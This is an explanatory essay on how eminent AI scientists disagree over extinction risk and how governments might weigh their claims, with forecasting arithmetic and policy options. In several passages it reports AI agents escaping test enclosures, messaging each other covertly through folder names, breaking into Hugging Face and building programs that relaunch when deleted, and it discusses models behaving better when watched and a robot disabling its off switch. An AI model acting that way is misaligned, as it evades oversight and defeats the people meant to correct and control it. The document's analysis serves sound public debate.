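# Public disagreement among eminent AI scientists and its effect on policymakers

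## The scientists, their claims and the problem for governments

Since 2023, several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence have disagreed in public about whether it could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think it could, and they have asked governments to act. Yann LeCun dismisses the idea. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI systems. Their disagreement matters to governments because legislators have been writing AI laws in the meantime, and few of them can judge the technical arguments for themselves. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable models, after eminent scientists had publicly supported and opposed it.

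Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass casualties or comparable damage short of extinction. Speakers use these terms loosely. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) lists Hinton's figure beside one of about 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei's figure covers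 extremely negative impacts in general. An official who compared these three figures would be comparing different events over different periods.

### Who the scientists are

Hinton, who is 78, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He spent most of his career at the University of Toronto and worked at Google until 2023. He told the makers of a documentary, described in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın babası Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı uyardı*, that he feels his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he ought to use all of it for this cause. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and, according to CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, the most cited scientist alive. He is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million,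 according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs.

Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and the online-course business Coursera, and he founded DeepLearning.AI. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the textbook that much of the field learned from. Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled photographs that helped set off the deep-learning boom, and led Stanford's AI laboratory. The chip maker AMD agreed on 29 September 2026 to buy her company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion in shares, and she is to become AMD's chief scientist once the deal closes, according to 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026).

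Li does not fit neatly into either camp. According to *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), she dislikes talk of AI "replacing" people, and in August 2026 she thought Silicon Valley should ask itself why the public was growing more afraid. These criticisms concern how the industry talks and do not address the probability of extinction.

### How the split became public

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. At a conference on 3 May he warned that humanity's survival is in danger when "smart things can outsmart us" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). He had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems reason, and he was not sure that a solution existed. The same day, Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic. Bengio had already joined a call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's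 best model at the time.

Objections came at once. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and ran a company in which Hinton had invested, called the alarm "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected instead that Hinton was passing over discrimination and abuse that AI already caused to worry about something farther off. Her point about priorities is compatible with thinking extinction likely.

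Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top US laboratories, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but LeCun and Ng did not. The statement included no probability, date or policy, which made it easy to sign but gave legislators little to act on.

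The quarrel became personal in October 2023. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that Big Tech companies were lying about some AI risks to shut down competition. Hinton replied on X that his departure from Google did not fit a theory of corporate conspiracy. LeCun, then at Meta, avoided the word "lying" and thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong, with a superiority complex that led them to believe only they could be trusted with the technology. Ng wrote in his newsletter that he most feared lobbyists would use overhyped risks to win rules that would suppress open-source software. Bengio wrote in Canada's Globe and Mail that the risks were keeping him up at night. A week earlier, he and Hinton had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. VentureBeat, which collected these exchanges,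 noted that the four men remained friends.

For the next two and a half years the positions hardly moved, but in 2026 others began to speak out. In July AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in the same month more than 1,000 technology employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Amodei then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September. By November Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at LeCun's former employer, Meta, was warning that people could lose control of self-improving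 AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The sceptics did not change their views. Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, told NDTV, in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, that she wanted evidence rather than a fixation on one future event. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. On 22 November he accused Amodei of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw freely downloadable models and leave Amodei in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) quotes the accusation in full.

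### Four questions inside the split

The scientists are answering several questions at once, so "the experts disagree" is a poor summary of their debate. The questions are how soon very capable AI will arrive, whether it could escape human control, how likely a catastrophe is, and what to do now.

Bengio told CBS News that the Hugging Face attack, and before it the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, had made him think things could go wrong sooner. LeCun argued in Seoul in October that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Russell takes the risk of extinction very seriously, but he stressed to the news agency AFP that the fear does not concern current systems. He rates human misuse, such as a terrorist attack with AI's help, as the bigger danger of the next year or two. A legislator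 asking only about the next two years might find him closer to the sceptics than his reputation suggests.

The dispute over control is clearest in how the scientists interpret the Hugging Face attack. Hinton's general worry is that a system with a goal will work out intermediate aims, some of which may set it against people even though nobody intended harm. Ma (2026) put that argument in the headline of *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. LeCun thinks the agents did what their operators had asked, inside badly built test enclosures. Ng also sees engineering faults. In remarks reported in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that no one controls an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. Bengio in effect replies that today's training resembles policing a motorway with speed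 detectors, because drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and AI systems already behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. If he is right, Ng's cycle of finding and fixing problems fails at the first step. Experiments can provide evidence on whether he is right, and the answer looks likely to change the mind of someone in the dispute.

Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is at least a million times higher and covers less than a third of that time. Some people on neither side distrust such estimates altogether. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific", and Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, would say only that the risk is "not zero".

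None of these answers leads neatly to a policy. Bengio wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. Ng would hold the people who run AI responsible for what it does, and he concedes that important engineering work remains. Abbass thinks the situation is controllable but still wants governments to regulate AI. Amodei, whose estimate is 25 per cent, runs a company that builds ever more capable systems.

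### The layperson's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed the position of someone caught between such people in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). His novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no expertise with which to settle the matter. Much of what experts say is, in Goldman's term, esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check it. He lists five sources of evidence that the novice might use instead:

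1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. the number of other experts who agree with each side;
3. appraisals of the two by other experts, including prizes and qualifications;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help. A listener who cannot follow the premises can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as some evidence, but it may show only who debates better. Posts on X are an especially bad place to look for such evidence.

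Numbers carry weight only so far as the people counted have made up their minds independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. X's belief raises the odds of H by the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

Suppose a second scientist, Y, also believes H. If Y accepts whatever X says, Y would believe H whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for Y is 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence. If Y is partly independent of X, it adds some. On 11 November 2026, for example, Hinton warned that an AI takeover could come within 18 months and said he would pass the warning on to government leaders that week. La Nouvelle Tribune's account shows that the forecast was Christiano's. Hinton's reputation will make officials take it more seriously, but they should probably not count it as two estimates.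 Small samples also mislead. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of the five contributors answered no, which shows that doubters are easy to find but very little about their share of the field. Surveys measure that share better, though they also find wide disagreement.

Appraisals by other experts normally help outsiders tell authorities from cranks, but they do not help here because one committee gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the same prize for the same work. The prize also recognises the invention of a technology, which takes a different skill from forecasting its effects on the world.

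The scientists have differing interests. Ng argues that companies stoke fear to gain publicity, impress investors and burden free competitors, and a government would be foolish to ignore that possibility. But LeCun runs an AI company, Hinton gave up a post at Google, and Bengio's nonprofit depends on governments that presumably take the danger seriously. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he is pleased Anthropic warns about its own technology. Ng, however, sees such warnings as a sales technique.

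Goldman puts more hope in track records, since a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. His example is an eclipse, which a novice cannot predict but can see on the day. Hooker uses this test against those alarmed about AI, recalling that Altman once thought GPT-2, a 2019 model that now seems quaint, too dangerous to release. But the extinction claim never becomes checkable in a useful way. If it comes true, nobody will be left to revise their trust, and ten years without a catastrophe would hardly refute an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years. Shorter-term predictions can be checked, such as Hinton's, who told the Guardian in November that he expects a "Chernobyl"-like event by the end of 2027, for example an AI attack that causes a large blackout or brings down the financial system for a week.

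### How a split weakens a single voice

When these tests do not settle whom to trust, a warning from someone of Hinton's standing can lose its force in three ways.

A listener who hears one expert say yes and an equally good one say no may give them equal weight and go back to whatever he believed before. That is reasonable with plain yes-or-no testimony, but when the experts give probabilities it is a mistake to treat the risk as zero. The ordinary average of Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent and Ng's one in 10 million is 5 to 10 per cent. The geometric average (multiply the two and take the square root) is between one in 10,000 and one in 7,000. Both averages are crude, because the two men had different periods in mind, but even the lower one is a thousand times Ng's estimate. The result depends heavily on how a listener combines the estimates, and hardly any listener does so explicitly.

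Policymakers may also choose the expert who shares their view. Opponents of regulation and supporters of a pause can each cite a Turing laureate. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in November when arguing for action. When that happens, Hinton strengthens the convictions of people who already agreed with him and loses influence over the people he most needs to persuade.

The third possibility is that the listener infers that nobody knows. This does more damage than the experts cancelling each other out, because a new expert could break a tie but can do little to restore trust in the whole field. The inference is partly reasonable, since estimates differ by a factor of a million. But it does not suggest that the risk is small, because ignorance is as compatible with a high risk as with a low one.

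Governments can respond to the split in three broad ways. They can collect evidence before imposing costly rules, on the grounds that the split shows the science is unsettled (the evidence-first view). They can dismiss the extinction claim as too weak or speculative to guide policy, however eminent the people who make it (the set-aside view). Or they can act now, on the grounds that serious disagreement about a very large harm is itself a reason to act (the precaution view).

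## The view that evidence should come before costly rules

People who hold the evidence-first view take the gap between Ng's and Hinton's estimates as a sign that neither man has measured anything. Two engineers who had tested the same bridge would not disagree so widely. If the estimates are guesses, they argue, a government should learn more before restricting companies and researchers because of them.

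Few people in this camp oppose every rule. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), a group of seventeen researchers that included Fei-Fei Li, asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only where policy is "highly committal". They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. California was debating SB 1047 at the time, and Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar appeal to empirical evidence when he vetoed the bill.

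The group did not define "highly committal". One of its members, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, came closer to a definition in 2026 with Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure extraordinary to the degree that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies that are not doing the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration. A ban on publishing powerful models would meet at least the first two criteria, while a duty to publish safety results would hardly count as extraordinary.

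### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecaster's number must therefore be able to explain it to the people affected. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for their evidence. They think people should ask the same about a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI, and they know of only three ways to answer.

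The most common way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash looks at a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group always takes judgement, and the estimates of two insurers with different data might differ by 20 per cent. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, belongs to wider classes such as failed negotiations. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

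Forecasters who lack past cases can sometimes reason from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Using data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics, they can also estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a human-level system would need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control of such a system.

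The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained to predict public events, were paid to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read their reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

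A forecaster's good track record can make up for a missing explanation, as it does in election forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that it cannot do so here. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so rates a one-in-a-million event as ten thousand times more likely than it is.

- F and G differ only on the events rarer than ε, which are a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected lead under the logarithmic score (a standard measure of forecasting accuracy) is roughly of size ε.
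- Over all events F's lead is therefore of size ε².
- Luck moves the average score over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N), so F's lead stands out only when N reaches about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts.

With the Brier score, which squares each error, the number is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These figures overstate the difficulty because they have F and G forecasting different events, so luck affects each score separately. Suppose instead that both answer the same thousand questions, all about events with true chances below 1 per cent. About five of the events will happen, G will have predicted ten, and F will usually score better. A tournament could therefore identify someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, but it could not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction by AI. The argument therefore rests mostly on the lack of a reference class.

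They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They leave aside reasons forecasters might guess too low, since they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that current estimates were "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

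Aryeh Englander applied the same test to Narayanan and Kapoor in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about a probability nobody has measured. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is open to a similar complaint because it chooses a reference class for AI by comparing it to electricity and the internet. One critic, who thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, objects in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs in that class.

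Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect extinction estimates ever to become reliable enough to use, so they see little point in waiting for better ones. They want policies whose value does not depend on such estimates. Bommasani and his co-authors are more hopeful that research on particular dangers will give governments evidence to act on, and for them that hope justifies delay.

### When waiting pays

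Some critics of regulation want any rule aimed at preventing extinction "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes these words in order to oppose them. Whether waiting is wise depends on the value of information, which is how much a decision improves when someone learns more before making it. Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence can arrive before the harm, could change the decision, and costs less to collect than the wrong rule it might prevent.

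Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $20 billion and fully prevents a disaster that would cost $300 billion. Officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. They could find out for certain with a study costing $1 billion.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% × 300 = $30 billion |
| Impose the rule now | $20 billion |
| Study first, and impose the rule only if the danger is real | 1 + 10% × 20 = $3 billion |

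Studying first saves $17 billion, because nine times out of ten the government never needs the rule. If q is the chance that a real danger strikes before the study ends, the expected cost of waiting is 1 + 0.1 × [300q + 20(1 − q)], or 3 + 28q billion dollars, and waiting remains the better choice until q reaches about 61 per cent. If the disaster would cost $3 trillion, that limit falls to about 6 per cent. Waiting is harder to justify as the potential harm grows, so this reasoning supports the evidence-first view much better for ordinary harms than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 10 per cent. They warn that multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God.

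The quality of the evidence matters as much as its timing. If the study misses a real danger half the time, the expected cost of waiting in the first example rises from $3 billion to $17 billion, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Bengio claims that AI systems behave better when they can tell they are being tested, which would cause studies to miss dangers in this way.

How long governments can wait for evidence depends on which scientist is right. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams, and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If either is right, most research programmes would finish too late. As a partial answer, Bommasani and his co-authors want scientists to set up early-warning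 tests as soon as possible and write a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does, and a government with such a plan would lose less time arguing after a danger was found.

Governments may also fail to act on evidence they have in time. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* Narayanan and Kapoor recall a 2019 report, from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. This precedent gives some reason to doubt that better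 evidence about AI will produce better policy.

A mistaken rule can do harm beyond the paperwork it creates. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI models to be costly and to buy little time, since rivals can match the best models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They would rather spend on what they call resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing hospitals and power grids. These measures would help no matter who is right about the risk of extinction.

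### Who holds the evidence

The calculation above assumes that somebody can do the study. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get, because AI companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their cause. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a later example. According to ElcomSoft, a maker of forensic software, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had been inside its systems, but it did not know which model the agent was or who was running it. It found out five days later, when OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own.

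Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly warn them not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A good safety record can also mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, its nine successful launches made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings about the tenth.

Casper and his co-authors therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information at little cost. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February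 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one of the fifteen fully in place, a government AI institute.

Critics also question the motives behind this view. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of World Labs, had industry ties. A writer at Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had already noted in 2024 that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted catastrophic risk and opposed SB 1047. Calling for evidence could therefore be a polite way to avoid addressing that risk.

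The evidence-first side has a good answer on process rules. Bommasani and his co-authors had applied their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policy, and in the same text they favoured more transparency and suggested a registry of capable models. They had not made clear whether governments should compel any of this. In July 2025 the same seventeen people and three others recommended in *Science* that governments require major AI companies to disclose their safety practices to the public and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and they listed industry ties, including Li's at World Labs. Bommasani also told Stanford HAI, in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, that policymakers could help scientists reach a consensus, even if only about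 what remains uncertain.

The two sides agree on disclosure and disagree mainly about whether to restrict AI development while the evidence comes in. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides supported all three.

### What would show the view right or wrong

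The evidence-first view would prove right if disclosure and testing narrowed the disagreement about particular dangers, such as AI's help with biological weapons, and governments then wrote rules based on the findings. It would also gain support if engineers fixed each failure during a few years of close monitoring, as Ng expects. The view would fail if a catastrophe came before any finding met its standard of evidence, or if models that had passed their tests behaved dangerously in use. It would also fail if the evidence arrived and governments ignored it, as they did with pandemics.

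People who hold this view have not said what evidence would be enough. Bommasani and his co-authors called for a blueprint but did not specify its contents, and Casper and his co-authors describe the milestones they set as "unworkably vague". Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay after the Hugging Face attack with its conclusion unchanged. This is consistent with their view, since one break-in does not provide a reference class for estimating the risk of extinction, but it gives officials little idea of what would change their minds. Unless a government writes down in advance which test result or incident would trigger which rule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is gathering evidence or has set the risk aside.

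## The view that extinction risk can be set aside

A government can take AI seriously without giving any weight to extinction risk, for example by passing laws on fraud, privacy or cyberattacks. LeCun and Ng both think the extinction claim should not guide policy, though LeCun's argument is mainly about the technology and Ng's is mainly about how governments act when they are frightened.

### LeCun's technical argument

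At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very limited and will not lead to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun thinks this teaches them too little about the physical world to foresee the effects of an action as a person can. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build "world models" instead. Its design, JEPA, forms an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how they will change, so that a system can choose its actions by their likely results.

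In Seoul a month later he said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity. According to 박, he thinks that outside mathematics and software it only replays knowledge people have already built up. He also expects progress to stay gradual. The rest of his case depends heavily on that, because gradual progress would let engineers see small failures before large ones.

LeCun doubts language models, but not AI in general. He told the VivaTech conference in June that AMI Labs' approach could produce systems that plan, reason and perhaps reach human intelligence, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Investors have given the company $1.03 billion to pursue this approach. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason to set aside extinction risk, and LeCun's case will depend on his other arguments.

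One of LeCun's arguments is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people seek power over one another because they descend from social animals whose rank affected their survival. In their view, AI does not develop this way, so a very clever machine need not want power. Russell replied online that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without an instinct for power, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a bare goal with no safeguards. Both men therefore accept that a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but they disagree about how hard it is to choose a good one.

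The July attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence on this. LeCun, who blames the test enclosures, told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, makes it harder to accept LeCun's claim that the agents only did as they were asked. Its *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set the agents a test that required exploiting a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of an internal service. About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 700 broke into Hugging Face, where they built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted. Bad enclosures explain how the agents got out, but not why some put a group that nobody had asked them to form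 ahead of their own tasks. LeCun could fairly reply that the agents were still trying to solve the test and that none of this required a drive to dominate.

Ng treats the remaining risks as engineering problems. He said in Seoul that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. He was arguing against a slowdown, but the comparison also supports regulation. Aviation authorities must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and official investigators publish the causes of crashes. A legislator who took the comparison literally would vote for compulsory testing and incident reports. Aviation engineers can also find and fix faults, as Ng admires, only because they survive to study each crash. To answer this objection, LeCun has to argue that AI's failures will start small.

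### Ng's argument about open models

According to Constantin, Ng told the US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies hype fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. He explained their motive in New Delhi in October 2026. A company may spend billions of dollars training a model, only for a research group to release one that anyone can use for free. NDTV Profit quotes him calling this "a huge competitive threat". LeCun, too, thinks governments should fear big companies shaping the rules against new rivals more than they fear extinction, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

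A rule can hurt open models, which anyone may download, without mentioning them. Once a developer has published such a model, people can copy and alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. A law might make developers liable for whatever users do, or require them to be able to switch a model off. A company that runs its model on its own computers could comply at some cost, but a university that gives its model away could not, so for the university the law would amount to a ban.

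In NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, Ng names AI's hacking abilities among its risks. He also worries that talk of uncontrollable machines gives companies an excuse to blame a rogue AI when their own products do damage.

How far safety rules threaten open models depends on how legislators write them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced in July 2026. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An early critic conceded that the bill would not kill open source but condemned it anyway, because a regulator could later change the thresholds. thezvi complains that critics accuse such bills of killing open source even when the bills don't restrict open models in practice. But he also argues that no law can let everyone publish any model and still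 prevent a catastrophe that an open model might cause. To that extent, Ng's fear is well founded. To decide how much openness to give up, a government must then ask how likely the catastrophe is, which is the question Ng wants it to drop.

### The argument from present harms

Other critics want governments to focus on the harm AI already does. Margaret Mitchell made this objection to Hinton in 2023. Weeks earlier, she had joined the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major in replying to the letter that called for a six-month pause. They argued that the letter dwelt on imagined digital minds and ignored exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

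Such harms are easy to document:

- **Discrimination.** In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time and about dark-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time.
- **Surveillance.** In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.
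- **Fraud.** In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

Legislators can act on cases like these without knowing the probability of extinction. The harms have victims and court records, and officials can check whether a remedy works. Legislators also have limited time and staff, so a hearing on extinction may take the place of one on facial recognition.

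In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that one concern did not displace the other among the public, though parliaments may face a stronger trade-off because their time is limited. European legislators addressed both the engineering risks Ng wants to prioritise and the one he dismisses. Constantin points out that one recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the EU's AI Act names cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves.

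Many people who argue from present harms want more regulation than governments now impose. Mitchell and her co-authors asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and make synthetic media recognisable. Evan Greer, director of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, distrusts the AI companies as much as Ng does. But in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Greer calls for strict regulation to hold them accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. Greer also wants people to believe the companies when they call their technology dangerous. An official who cited Greer's argument as a reason not to regulate the industry would be misusing it.

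### The reasons that political leaders give

President Trump has publicly dismissed extinction risk. On 10 September 2026, when reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Mason 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He was concerned instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. The same week, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

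Four days later Trump called the fear a hoax in a series of posts. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also appealed to economic growth, saying he expected AI and data centres to outdo oil, gold and the internet as engines of the economy, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, which adds that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies with AI projects. On 21 September he repeated that he was "not going to stifle Growth". He did promise to be careful, and said in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies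 would rein things in if necessary. Because prosecutors mostly act after a crime, this could help against fraud but would not prevent extinction.

None of these reports quotes Trump citing LeCun, Ng or the disagreement among scientists. He cites China, growth and his distrust of people who predict disaster. He compares AI risk with global warming, which he also calls a scam even though climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are heating the planet. Agreement among AI scientists therefore probably would not have persuaded him.

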